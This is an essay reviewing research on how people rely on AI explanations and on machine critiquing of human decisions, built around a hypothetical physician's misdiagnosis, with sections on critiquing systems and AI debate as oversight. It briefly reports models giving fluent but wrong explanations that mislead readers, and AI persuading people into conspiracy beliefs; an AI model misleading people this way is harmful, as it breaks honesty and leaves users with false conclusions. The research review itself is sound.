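People took about a minute per claim with the explanations, compared with two and a half minutes with the passages. But when GPT-3.5 was wrong, people who read its explanations did worse than chance. GPT-3.5's own verdicts were right 78% of the time, and people who read its explanations were less accurate than that. Many found the explanations convincing because they quoted the passages, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. Quotations help only if the reader can tell that they are genuine and that they support the answer.

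Showing people both the passages and the explanation reduced over-reliance, and so did showing them arguments for both sides. Neither approach made people more accurate than showing them the passages alone.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied links to sources instead of the passages themselves. They had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, and varied whether its answer was right, whether it gave an explanation and whether it gave clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources had the selective effect that the physician needs, making people rely more on right answers, though less strongly than explanations did, and less on wrong ones.

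Links to sources don't help much if people don't open them, and Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rarely opened them. They also cite evidence that AI search engines often give inaccurate sources and make statements that their sources don't support. The benefit of links therefore depends on how good the sources are and whether people have time to read them.

Contradictions inside an explanation are much easier to check, because the reader needs only the text. A rationale for the breathless man might state that his weight is stable and, two sentences later, that he has gained three kilograms since Monday. This check doesn't catch every error, since an explanation without contradictions can still be entirely wrong. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction than when it had none or when there was no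 explanation. However, only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one, and the researchers used naturally occurring contradictions instead of adding them at random, so the questions may account for some of the difference.

### Finding the mistake in a long chain of thought

A chain of thought gives a reader more to check, but longer chains take more effort to check. If reading twenty paragraphs takes longer than answering the question, the effort-based account of checking predicts that people will skip them.

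*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether readers notice errors planted in a model's reasoning. Across 400 moral scenarios with images and text, the researchers left something out of the reasoning, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail, and varied how confident the model sounded. People who agreed with the model's verdict tended to report trusting it, but neither agreement nor trust corresponded to whether they had found the error. Those who agreed often seem not to have checked the reasoning. Moral questions may have no answer that a reader can verify, but she can see a contradiction in the reasoning whether or not she agrees with the verdict.

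Some researchers are therefore building tools that direct readers to the weak steps in a model's reasoning. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports a survey of nine experienced users of reasoning models, eight of whom said they reviewed the models' reasoning sometimes or often. Ordinary users probably check less, since the survey recruited people who knew these models very well. The researchers then designed a tool that automatically detects likely errors and displays them for the user to inspect.

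Such a tool could make checking much easier, as the blue line did in the mazes. But an automatic detector will miss some errors, whereas the blue line marked them all. A physician who checks only the flagged steps has to trust the detector about the rest.

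## What a machine must say to show that a human judgment is wrong

A physician who diagnoses heart failure may be able to check every step of a machine's argument for pneumonia and still not learn what is wrong with her own argument. To give her a good reason to change her mind, the machine would have to identify that fault. Even a contrastive explanation of why the model predicted pneumonia rather than heart failure may not do this, because the model may not have used the facts that persuaded her.

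Klein (2015), in *Domination Versus Domestication*, gives an example of a person and a machine disagreeing. A GPS system directs a driver in an unfamiliar area to turn left, which seems wrong to him. If a friend were reading the map, he would ask "Are you sure?" or just "Left?", and the friend would understand that he wanted a reason. He can't question the GPS system that way. According to Klein, such systems can't take the driver's perspective to work out what would satisfy him. They can estimate how long each route will take, but the driver wants them to consider whether their assumptions are plausible.

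Klein hopes AI can become a collaborator, which he thinks requires more than accuracy. People trust colleagues who want them to succeed, whose thinking they understand, who admit mistakes, and who make similar trade-offs when values conflict. Part of the essay is dated because anyone can now ask a language model whether it is sure and get a fluent reply, though the reply may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

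Klein's demands all concern the machine's reasoning, but a good collaborator would sometimes have to find faults in the driver's reasoning too. The friend might reply, "You're thinking of the old bridge, but it closed last year." This tells the driver which of his assumptions is mistaken, and he can check by looking for a road sign. To say it, the friend has to guess why the driver expected to go straight on.

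### Three faults in one diagnosis

In this hypothetical case, the breathless man arrives at 8:40. By 8:50 the physician has noted his history of heart failure and his swollen ankles, and entered heart failure as her diagnosis. She gives him a diuretic at 9:00. At 9:20 the laboratory reports his level of NT-proBNP, a substance the heart releases under strain, but she doesn't open the result. The level is almost the same as at his last routine clinic visit, when he was well, so a sudden worsening of his heart failure is less likely. By 11:00 he is breathing more easily, and she takes this as proof that fluid in his lungs was the problem.

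Overlooking the result is the easiest of her faults to detect. The machine must establish that the result exists, that she hasn't opened it, and that it helps to distinguish the two diagnoses. A hospital's record system can log the first two facts. The third requires medical knowledge. Without that knowledge, the machine would alert her to every unopened result. It should show her both NT-proBNP levels and explain which diagnosis the comparison favours. She can check the numbers in a minute by opening the two reports.

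Bayes' rule shows how much the result matters. Her odds of heart failure against pneumonia after a new finding should be her previous odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding with heart failure divided by its probability with pneumonia. In this invented calculation, the ratio is 1/3 for the fever and 1/4 for the unchanged NT-proBNP. The calculation assumes that he has exactly one of the two conditions, and that the findings are independent of each other once we know which one he has.

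| Evidence considered | Odds of heart failure to pneumonia | Probability of heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| History and swollen ankles | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Fever as well | 4 × 1/3 = 1.33 to 1 | 57% |
| Unchanged NT-proBNP as well | 1.33 × 1/4 = 0.33 to 1 | 25% |

A physician who had considered everything except the blood result would be right to favour heart failure. Her reasoning could be faultless, and the only useful criticism would be to tell her about the result.

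Her conclusion from the man's improvement has a causal gap, and to detect it the machine must know what else changed at about the same time and how the drug is supposed to work. If a nurse started oxygen at 9:05, the oxygen could have eased his breathing whichever condition he had. The improvement would then have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change the odds. The drug, a diuretic, works largely by making the kidneys pass more water, which helps to draw fluid out of the lungs. If he has passed almost no urine since 9:00, an important step between the drug and the improvement is missing.

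The machine should tell her about the oxygen and the missing step. She can check the nurse's chart for the time he was given oxygen, and she can measure his urine. Together, these checks show that his improvement is poor evidence for heart failure, though neither proves that he has pneumonia.

The third possible fault is a bias, a tendency to stick to her first diagnosis. It is the hardest to detect because a single decision rarely reveals a tendency. She had good reason to enter heart failure at 8:50, when its probability was 80%. To detect the bias, the machine would need a record of when she formed the diagnosis, what evidence arrived later, and how she has responded to late evidence in other patients.

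For example, the machine might find 80 of a doctor's earlier patients who had a history of heart failure and blood results that pointed to an infection. For 40 of them, the laboratory was quick and she saw the results before she entered a diagnosis, and she diagnosed heart failure in 10. For the other 40, the laboratory was slow and the results came after her first diagnosis, and her final diagnosis was heart failure in 25. The order of the evidence shouldn't affect her conclusions, but if the two groups were otherwise alike, it did.

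The machine should give her these figures and point out that she entered today's diagnosis before the blood results arrived. She can't reliably check such a charge by examining her own thoughts, since people sincerely give reasons for choices they never made. But she can check the count against the records, and ask a colleague who hasn't heard her opinion to diagnose the man from the same evidence. Even if the charge is true, she may be right about this patient, because a biased person often reaches the correct answer.

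### Inferring mistakes from outcomes

A person's disagreement with a model doesn't show that she is wrong. Economists have used records of past decisions to find out when people's judgments are mistaken. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied judges in New York City who decided which defendants to release before trial. State law required the judges to consider the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court, so the researchers trained a model to predict that risk.

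Comparing the model's predictions with what happened was not enough, because outcomes are available only for the defendants whom judges released. Nobody knows whether the others would have returned to court. A judge may have jailed a defendant because of something worrying that was not in the data, in which case released defendants whose records look similar are a poor guide to how that defendant would have behaved.

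The researchers' solution relied on the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, although they hear similar cases. Here is a simplified version with invented figures, in which two judges each decide 1,000 cases:

| | Defendants released | Failures to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 180 |
| Strict judge | 800 | 144 |
| Lenient judge's releases, without the 100 that the model rates riskiest | 800 | 125 |

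The strict judge jailed 100 more people than the lenient judge and had 36 fewer failures to appear. If the model had chosen 100 extra people to jail from among those the lenient judge released, it would have prevented 55 failures to appear. The researchers would know how all 100 behaved because the lenient judge released them. The strict judge therefore jailed the wrong people, at least if the aim was to prevent such failures.

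In the New York data, judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues estimated that following the model could reduce failures to appear by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or reduce the number jailed by up to about 42% with no more failures to appear. These figures are less certain than the comparison between judges because they also require estimating how jailed defendants would have behaved.

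Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) used a related approach in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, which examines how emergency physicians decide whom to test for a heart attack. They used test results to see which tested patients had the disease, and looked for later heart problems and deaths among untested patients. They found that physicians tested many patients whose risk was predictably low and who did not benefit. Physicians also left some predictably high-risk patients untested, and those patients went on to have serious problems.

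Finding both errors together is important because financial incentives don't easily explain why physicians would test the wrong people. A hospital that earns money from tests might do too many, and one that is short of money might do too few. Mullainathan and Obermeyer also compared shifts when physicians tested more with shifts when they tested less, and the comparison supported their conclusion.

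### Other goals and broken legs

A decision that looks like a mistake may serve a goal that the model leaves out. A judge might accept a higher risk that a defendant won't appear because the defendant would lose his job if jailed. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues tested some other goals and found that a rule based on their model could reduce every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities in jailing. But researchers can test only the goals they think of and can measure. For example, an emergency physician may leave a high-risk patient untested because the patient has said he would refuse heart treatment.

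One way to find out a user's goals is to ask. Irandoust (2006), in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, a survey for the Canadian defence department, describes JANUS, a program that criticised kitchen designs. Its users entered their goals on a form. TraumaTIQ, a program for treating injured patients, inferred the physician's goals from her actions. A wrong inference could produce a pointless criticism, such as telling a left-handed cook to put the dishwasher to the right of the sink.

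The person may also know a fact that is missing from the machine's data. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, because he goes almost every week. Somebody who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. The formula may still be the best that anyone could build from past data, since broken legs are too rare to have much effect on it.

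The physician's equivalent of the broken leg might be learning from the patient that he left his heart medicines at home when he went on holiday two weeks ago. This would make heart failure much more likely, but a model without access to their conversation would have data showing only that a pharmacy had supplied the medicines. A machine that criticises her diagnosis should therefore let her add facts and then check whether its criticism still holds.

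Relevant facts are missing from the records quite often. Irandoust describes a study by Kuilboer and colleagues in which human reviewers criticised general practitioners' decisions from their records. Over 87 visits, the reviewers made 90 requests for more information, and the practitioners answered 64% of them. The reviewers then changed 26% of their comments and added 15 new ones. A program that could see only the records would have lacked the information to make those revisions.

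People can also treat too many facts as broken legs, as Meehl and his colleagues later warned. Swollen ankles are a reason to suspect heart failure, but they are common enough in 81-year-olds that they shouldn't override everything else. To test whether judges' extra information helped them, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a second model to imitate the judges' decisions. This model couldn't see the defendants in court, so it should have done worse than the judges if what the judges saw there was useful, but it did better. So judges' departures from their usual pattern made their decisions worse on average, though some departures may have been right.

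### Wrong, but for what reason?

None of this explains why a particular judge released a defendant. The judge may have misread the defendant's record, been impressed by his manner in court, or been tired. Outcomes can show that a judgment was bad without showing which step in the reasoning was wrong.

The physician could reach an 80% probability of heart failure in three ways. She could overlook both the fever and the blood result. She could consider both, which should give her odds of 1 to 3, but then treat the man's improvement as 12 times more likely with heart failure than with pneumonia. Her odds would then be 1/3 × 12 = 4 to 1, or 80%. Or she could see all the evidence and refuse to change her first estimate.

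The machine's remark should depend on why the doctor's diagnosis is wrong. If she has seen the blood result, reminding her of it will only annoy her. If she missed it, a warning about sticking to first impressions is insulting and doesn't tell her what she missed. The machine can narrow down the possibilities by checking which results she opened or asking her what she based the diagnosis on. Her answer may not be entirely accurate, but it would give the machine an argument to examine.

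Data on many decisions can suggest common causes of error. Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared the symptoms that influenced physicians' testing decisions with those that predicted heart attacks. Physicians seemed to use too simple a model of risk and to give too much weight to symptoms that are striking or typical of a heart attack, such as chest pain. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. It might justify a general warning to physicians, but it can't establish that chest pain distorted a particular physician's judgment of a particular patient.

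### Comparing plans and analysing them

In the 1980s, long before these studies, programmers began building machines that criticise people's decisions. These critiquing systems take a description of a problem and a person's proposed solution, and comment on the solution's faults. Hagglund (1993), in *Introducing expert critiquing systems*, credits the medical researcher Perry Miller with bringing the idea to a wide audience.

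Miller's first such program, ATTENDING, criticised plans for anaesthesia. As Irandoust describes it, the program broke an anaesthetist's plan into goals and subgoals, then evaluated each part from the top down, using solutions it generated itself. Where several choices were acceptable, Miller's approach was to weigh their risks and benefits and check whether the anaesthetist's choice fell within the acceptable range. Miller found that such programs needed a narrow subject and moved on to the treatment of high blood pressure. He thought the programs were best suited to tasks that require a physician to remember many procedures, risks, side effects and costs.

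ONCOCIN, a program that advised on cancer treatment, originally gave physicians its own recommendation. Their most frequent complaint was that they had to override it even when their own plan was only slightly different. Its developers, Langlotz and Shortliffe, therefore had the physician enter her plan first. The program then compared her plan with its own and, if it determined that the difference was worth mentioning, explained it. She could ask for more detail about the rules behind the explanation.

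Both programs used differential critiquing, which compares the person's plan with the machine's own. Analytical critiquing instead checks the person's plan directly for known kinds of fault. For the breathless man, a differential system would report that it had diagnosed pneumonia, that the physician had diagnosed heart failure, and that the two diagnoses required different drugs. An analytical system could report, without making its own diagnosis, that the physician's diagnosis didn't account for the fever and that she hadn't opened a relevant blood result.

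Two plans can differ without either being wrong. Irandoust notes that differential critiquing can confuse people when a problem has several good solutions, and can push them towards the machine's solution even if their own was just as good. If the two approaches are fundamentally different, the machine can only report that its own approach works well, which doesn't explain what is wrong with the person's.

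Analytical critiquing is better at naming faults, but it finds only the faults that its designers anticipated. AIDA, a program for identifying antibodies in patients' blood, shows what a fairly thorough list looks like. It checked for five things:

1. The person ruled out something that the evidence didn't rule out, or made another positive error.
2. She failed to rule out something that she should have.
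3. She skipped part of the standard procedure.
4. Her answer didn't fit the data.
5. Her answer was improbable given how common each antibody is.

Similar checks would catch several of the physician's faults. She skipped a step when she left the result unopened, and her answer doesn't fit the fever well. But no check on the list covers the oxygen, so a designer would have to add one for other causes of an improvement. If an analytical system reports no faults, that means only that it found none of the faults it looks for.

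The two approaches also need different amounts of knowledge. A spelling checker can criticise a letter it couldn't have written, and JANUS could object to a badly placed appliance without being able to design a kitchen. A system can therefore be useful before it knows enough to solve the whole problem. But Hagglund points out that a complete critiquing system is usually harder to build than an advice program. It must find a good solution and also deal with the many other solutions people might propose.

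### Matching repairs to biases

Barry Silverman, an engineer at George Washington University, wanted critiquing systems to correct the reasons for people's errors as well as the errors themselves. Silverman and Wenig (1993), in *Engineering expert critics for cooperative systems*, start by dividing the available facts and steps, which they call cues, into groups. For the physician, four of the groups would be:

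| Kind of cue | Example | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, but she relies on it | The improvement that the oxygen could explain | A reason to stop relying on it |
| Relevant, and she uses it | The history of heart failure | Nothing |
| Relevant and familiar, but she neglects it | The NT-proBNP result | A reminder |
| Relevant, but she doesn't know about it | The fact that amlodipine can make ankles swell | A short lesson |

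Silverman and Wenig attribute the neglect of familiar cues to bias and treat it differently from a lack of knowledge. A physician who knows how to interpret NT-proBNP doesn't need the test explained, but a hint to consider the patient's medicines won't help one who has never heard that amlodipine causes swelling. However, they define bias broadly. A physician might neglect a familiar test because she was interrupted, and a reminder would work just as well without a theory of why she neglected it.

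Silverman's largest program helped US Army staff at 17 sites write papers on equipment the Army was considering buying. Each paper had to state what the equipment must do to be effective in battle. Writers tended to focus on technical details and neglect how well the equipment would work for soldiers under stress. The program had about 1,500 rules for spotting such faults, 2,000 cards of explanatory text, and about 300 examples from earlier work.

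It used two main kinds of repair. "Influencers" gave hints, principles, and examples of good work to prevent errors. After an error, "debiasers" identified it, explained its cause and effect, and suggested a correction.

In one example, with details altered for security, a writer lists ways to judge a satellite communications system, including separate measures for messages received and messages sent. The program flags these as too specific for the senior officers who will read the paper and suggests a single measure, "Communications successfully completed", which he can accept, edit or reject. The criticism is correct, but the suggested measure drops the condition "in a dirty battlefield" from one of his original measures, so he adds it back.

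This is close to the criticism the physician needs, because it names a fault and gives a reason that the person can judge. But the program didn't work out why this writer had gone into too much detail. Its designers had studied Army writers, decided which biases were common, and written a response to each in advance. The program detected excessive detail by matching his answers against a list. If he had included the separate measures for a good reason, it would have given him the same explanation.

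People who rely too much on their own experience need a different correction. Irandoust and Boury-Brisset (2005), in *Supporting Critical Thinking with Critiquing Systems in Military C2 Environments*, cite Silverman's observation that specialists in attack helicopters most vividly imagine damage from enemy attack helicopters, and so give less thought to other threats. They propose a critic that retrieves similar past cases, so that planners also consider what happened to other people. A similar system might show the physician the final diagnoses of the last 100 patients with a history of heart failure, a fever and an unchanged NT-proBNP, and she could check whether those patients resembled hers.

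Silverman's programs mostly asked people to choose from menus, because the programs could do little with free text except search it for particular words. Silverman and Wenig hoped later researchers would overcome this limitation. A language model can now read a note such as "breathing better after diuretic, confirms heart failure" and compare it with the nurse's record of the oxygen. This makes it much easier to identify a person's argument. The model may still misread the argument or invent a fault, so its criticism must refer to something the physician can check.

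### Criticism that comes too late

ATTENDING, ONCOCIN and many other early systems waited until a person had finished a plan before criticising it. Their designers thought people would find this more acceptable than interruptions. Silverman and Mezher (1992) disagree in *Expert Critics in Engineering Design*, writing that criticism delivered all at once after the task "too often leads to user frustration".

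Silverman and Wenig draw on a program that criticised the placement of antennas on ships, where badly placed antennas interfere with each other. The program listed a design's faults only after the design was complete. Four people who supervised designers tried it, and Silverman and Wenig concluded from their reactions that users who are generally competent but lack knowledge of one part of a task need help before and during the task. Four supervisors are a very small sample, though Silverman's later experiments also favoured early help.

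Late criticism is frustrating partly because it creates extra work. A designer who learns at the end that her first antenna is in the wrong place may have to move all the others. Letting people decide when to ask for criticism doesn't solve this. Irandoust cites a study in which designers often didn't ask until repairs were no longer practical. By then, people have also committed to a solution. In research by Klaczynski and colleagues, people accepted information that supported their beliefs without much scrutiny, but searched hard for flaws in information that threatened those beliefs.

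For the physician, a delay could also harm the patient. If the machine waits until 11:00 to flag the blood result, a man with pneumonia has gone almost two hours longer than necessary without antibiotics. But constant interruptions would be dangerous too, because they can make people lose track of what they were doing. Irandoust takes one sensible rule from the designer Gerhard Fischer and his colleagues, which is to step in when someone has made a questionable choice that later choices are likely to depend on.

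By that rule, the machine might remind her at 9:00, as she orders the diuretic, that the NT-proBNP result is pending. At 9:20 it could show her the result next to the earlier one. It would mention the oxygen only if she recorded the man's improvement as evidence for heart failure. Silverman and Wenig similarly recommend that the program try a further repair only if the previous one hasn't removed the error. A physician who opened the result at 9:20 and changed her diagnosis would not see the remark about oxygen or her record with earlier patients.

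## Experiments with machines that criticise, question or argue both sides

Criticism helps the physician only if she can tell when it is true, and this matters more when her own diagnoses are more accurate. Suppose she diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly, and a program objects to 80% of her wrong diagnoses and 10% of her right ones. It will make 8 true criticisms and 9 false ones. If she accepts 70% of both kinds, and always finds the right diagnosis after accepting a true criticism, she corrects 5.6 mistakes on average and makes 6.3 new ones. If she accepts 70% of the true criticisms but only 20% of the false ones, she makes 1.8 new mistakes, so the program reduces her errors overall.

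Researchers have tested programs that criticise people's answers. They have also tested less direct challenges, such as making people think before they see advice, asking them questions, or giving them arguments on both sides. Many of these experiments measured whether people's decisions improved, but fewer measured what happened when the machine's objection was wrong.

### Criticism in a blood bank

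Technologists in blood banks identify antibodies in a patient's blood that could attack donated red cells. AIDA, the program with five kinds of check, criticises their work. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) compared technologists who used the program with technologists who had no decision support. Across four test cases, the group with the program made significantly fewer misdiagnoses (p < 0.000005).

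This is good evidence that a critiquing system can help people do their own jobs. The tiny p-value makes chance a poor explanation for the difference, but it doesn't measure how large the difference was. Because the other group had no support, the comparison can't separate the effect of criticism from the effect of having an expert program at hand. The program could also have led a few people to abandon right answers, even though the overall error rate was lower.

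Antibody identification suits this kind of help unusually well because it has a standard procedure and definite rules for excluding an antibody. A technologist who reads that she has excluded one too early can recheck the test results. The physician could check an unopened blood result just as easily, but she would find it harder to check a claim that she is giving too much weight to swollen ankles.

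### Anticipating the likely mistake

A contrastive explanation can use a person's own answer as the foil, but asking for that answer takes time and may influence a language model's reply. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had a program predict the person's answer instead.

Participants chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional people. One was Natalie, a 62-year-old retiree who wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and who likes indoor group activities. An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of the AI's choice, pilates. The contrastive explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, which may build muscle better, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

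To produce this, the researchers gave each exercise y a score for each person x:

f(x, y) = w · g(x, y)

Here g measures how well the exercise matches the person's fitness, goals and preferences, and the weights w set how much each match counts. The researchers learned one set of weights from an exercise scientist's choices and another from the choices of ordinary people. The program used the expert's weights to find the right answer and the ordinary people's weights to find the most likely wrong one. It then compared the two exercises item by item using the expert's weights, much as in the table of points for pneumonia and heart failure, and GPT-4 turned the differences into sentences.

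The analysis covered 628 people recruited online. They solved 5 problems alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then 5 more alone. The simulated AI gave the right answer on 10 of the 14.

| Help with the 14 problems | Correct with help | Matched the AI when it was wrong | Correct afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | – | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
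| Contrast with a predicted mistake | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer, given first | 57% | 59% | 43% |

People who had seen their likely mistake explained did significantly better on the final problems than people who had seen ordinary explanations (p = 0.02). The explanations taught them something about choosing exercises, although they didn't improve the assisted decisions. Similarly, a physician who learned from one patient that amlodipine makes ankles swell could use that fact with the next. The researchers tested people only minutes later, so they don't know whether the learning lasts.

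The prediction may not have mattered much. A fourth group with AI help saw a contrast with an alternative picked at random, and got 41% right afterwards. The difference between 41% and 47% was not quite significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that a random exercise was usually still a reasonable choice. In medicine a random diagnosis would often be absurd, so the quality of the prediction might matter more.

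The explanations were also less helpful to the people most set in their views, who arguably need correction most. Among those who saw their likely mistake explained, people who scored low on a questionnaire about considering other viewpoints got 42% right afterwards, compared with 52% for those who scored high.

### When the contrast is accurate but the answer is wrong

When the AI was wrong, people who had its help chose the right exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people who worked on the same problems without it. Explaining the likely mistake did nothing to prevent this. The 58% in the table exaggerates the AI's influence, because the researchers had it recommend the most common human mistake, which some people would have made anyway. But the fall from 29% to 14% is a fair measure of the harm.

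The reason is probably the choice of alternatives. Whenever the AI recommended the wrong exercise, the explanation compared it with an even worse one. The comparison could therefore be entirely true and still lead people to the better of two wrong answers. The physician would be in the same position if a program accurately explained to her why pneumonia fits the evidence better than heart failure, when the man actually had a blood clot in his lungs.

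The results for the group that answered first are more worrying. Earlier experiments had found that people follow wrong advice less often if they commit to an answer before seeing it, but this group followed it as often as everyone else. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an argument against someone's own answer is more persuasive, and that this cancelled the benefit of answering first. These participants also felt less competent and less free to decide than people who saw the contrast before answering. Silverman's complaint about criticism that arrives after the work is done seems to apply here, even though the work was only choosing an exercise.

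### Answering a person's own reasons

A prediction of what most people would think can be wrong about a particular person. In a 2024 experiment, the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand instead asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe the theory and the evidence that had persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

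The model persuaded people by supplying facts. In follow-up work, the effect disappeared when researchers told the model to persuade people without evidence. The effect remained when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so it doesn't seem to depend on special respect for machines.

This comes closest so far to the friend who explains that the old bridge has closed, because the model replies to the reason the person gave. But conspiracy theories are nearly always false, so even a bad argument against them would usually move people towards the truth if it persuaded them. The experiment couldn't show whether people were responding to good arguments or just to fluent, detailed ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, as well as research in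 which it persuaded people to give them up.

### Making people think first

Some researchers keep the explanation the same but change what the person has to do before using it. One way to do this is with a cognitive forcing function, which is anything that interrupts a quick judgment at the moment of decision and makes the person think the problem through. Hospitals use some, such as checklists and the "diagnostic time-out", in which a doctor stops to reconsider.

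*To Trust or to Think* asked people to look at a photograph of a meal, pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions and identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. The study tested three designs for showing these suggestions. People either had to click a button to see the suggestion, or had to answer before seeing it and could then revise their answer, or had to wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. The analysis covered 199 people, each of whom used two designs.

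| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but people with forcing still did much worse on these meals than people with no AI, who got 49% right. None of the three versions of forcing was significantly better than the others.

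Forcing also barely raised accuracy across all the meals. The AI was wrong on a quarter of them, so a rise from 8% to 27% on those meals should have added almost 5 percentage points to overall accuracy, but it rose by only one. This implies that accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 67% on the meals the AI got right. People who think harder before accepting advice seem to reject more of it, including some they should have accepted.

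Participants high in need for cognition, a personality trait reflecting how much someone enjoys mental effort, gained more from forcing than those low in it. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both groups find the ingredient, by 21 points in the high group and 17 in the low group. For the complete answer, which also required the best replacement, only the high group improved significantly, from 2% to 11%. The low group went from 3% to 6%.

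People found the systems with forcing more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less on average, though these two differences could have been due to chance. There was clearer evidence that people who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A hospital that chose a design by staff preference might well pick the one that misled staff most.

Thinking first can protect the physician against the machine's mistakes, but it doesn't help her find her own. She had already entered a diagnosis of heart failure by 8:50. Waiting another 30 seconds to see the model's answer would not have shown her the blood result, although a well-chosen checklist might have reminded her to look for it.

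### Asking instead of telling

A question can make people think and also direct them to the weak point in an argument. The program could ask the physician what else changed at about nine o'clock, instead of telling her that oxygen could explain the man's improvement. She would then have to find the oxygen herself, and she might be more convinced by a flaw she found than by one the program pointed out.

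In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), 204 people judged whether arguments about divisive social issues were logically valid. Some read an explanation from an AI that was always right, and others read the same sort of information rephrased as a question. People who got questions were significantly better at recognising flawed arguments than people who got explanations or no help.

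Surprisingly, withholding the answer worked better than giving it, even though the answer was never wrong. People who believed everything the AI told them would have made no mistakes, so those who read explanations must have ignored or misunderstood some of them. But because the AI was never wrong, the experiment couldn't show how people respond to false criticism. A question can contain a false assumption as easily as a statement can. If a program asks the physician why the man's weight hasn't changed, when he has gained three kilograms since Monday, she may look for a reason instead of checking the scales.

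Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* recommends the technique to designers but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and need testing on a system's actual users. *Questions* (2025) draws on Socratic questioning and explainable AI research to offer designers a taxonomy of questions for what it calls a "reflection machine".

Questions may also be the most tactful way to raise a suspected bias. A program could ask the physician what she would have diagnosed if the blood result had arrived before she examined the man's ankles. She would then be examining her own reasoning, whereas Danry's participants were finding flaws in somebody else's argument. In the exercise and meal experiments, no participant was told that they had a habit of sticking to first impressions. These experiments therefore give the least support to telling people about such a habit, which is the remark that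 most needs a record of their past decisions.

### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

Tim Miller, who surveyed how people explain things to each other, thinks that once a machine recommends an answer, its explanation becomes an argument for that answer, which the person can only accept or resist. His 2023 paper *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* instead proposes evaluative AI, in which the person suggests possible answers and the machine gives the evidence for and against each one without recommending any.

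One way to express such evidence is as a weight. If h is heart failure, and the only alternative is pneumonia, the weight of a finding e is

log₂ [P(e | h) / P(e | pneumonia)]

This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the person can add up the weights, and each whole unit doubles or halves the odds. With the invented figures for the breathless man, the physician would see this when she asked about heart failure:

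| Evidence | Weight for heart failure |
|---|---|
| Starting odds of 4 to 1, from his history and ankles | +2.0 |
| Fever | −1.6 |
| Unchanged NT-proBNP | −2.0 |

The second and third lines show her what she has overlooked without contradicting her diagnosis. The total is −1.6, or odds of about 1 to 3, so a program that also printed the total would in effect have given her a recommendation.

Miller and several colleagues, led by Thao Le, published a test of such a design in 2024. It made people's decisions more accurate and reduced over-reliance compared with two other designs, one that gave a recommendation and one that gave only an explanation. Under-reliance was slightly higher than with the recommendation. This is to be expected, because people can't follow correct advice they never receive, and the increase would be larger with a model that was right about 93 patients when the physician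 was right about 70.

Some people also dislike machines that comment on their decisions, though the design can apparently prevent this. Buçinca and colleagues describe an interactive version of evaluative AI in which people keep revising their hypotheses and see how the evidence fits each one. Unlike criticism delivered once at the end, this version did not seem to make people less satisfied.

Presenting evidence for both sides has been less successful when a language model writes it as prose, as in the experiment on checking claims against Wikipedia. A model asked to argue against a true claim will still do so, and two paragraphs of equal length can make a settled question look open. A list of weights at least shows when one side has very little evidence.

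### Two models argue before a judge

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a person who knows less than they do decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise machines more capable than themselves. It depends on the claim that defending a falsehood against a capable opponent is harder than exposing one. If one model tells the physician that the man's NT-proBNP has tripled, the other has an incentive to show her the two reports.

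In a 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues, people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 after hearing either one AI adviser or two arguing opposite sides. They were more accurate with two, including some who had started with mistaken views.

In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, judges answered questions about a story they could not read, while two language models that had read it argued for different answers and quoted passages in support. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they answered with no help. Much of that gain must come simply from hearing evidence about the story.

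In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues tested how much an opponent helps judges find the right answer. They used the same kind of question but had people do the arguing. They compared debate, in which two people argued for opposing answers, with consultancy, in which one adviser argued for a single answer that was wrong half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy.

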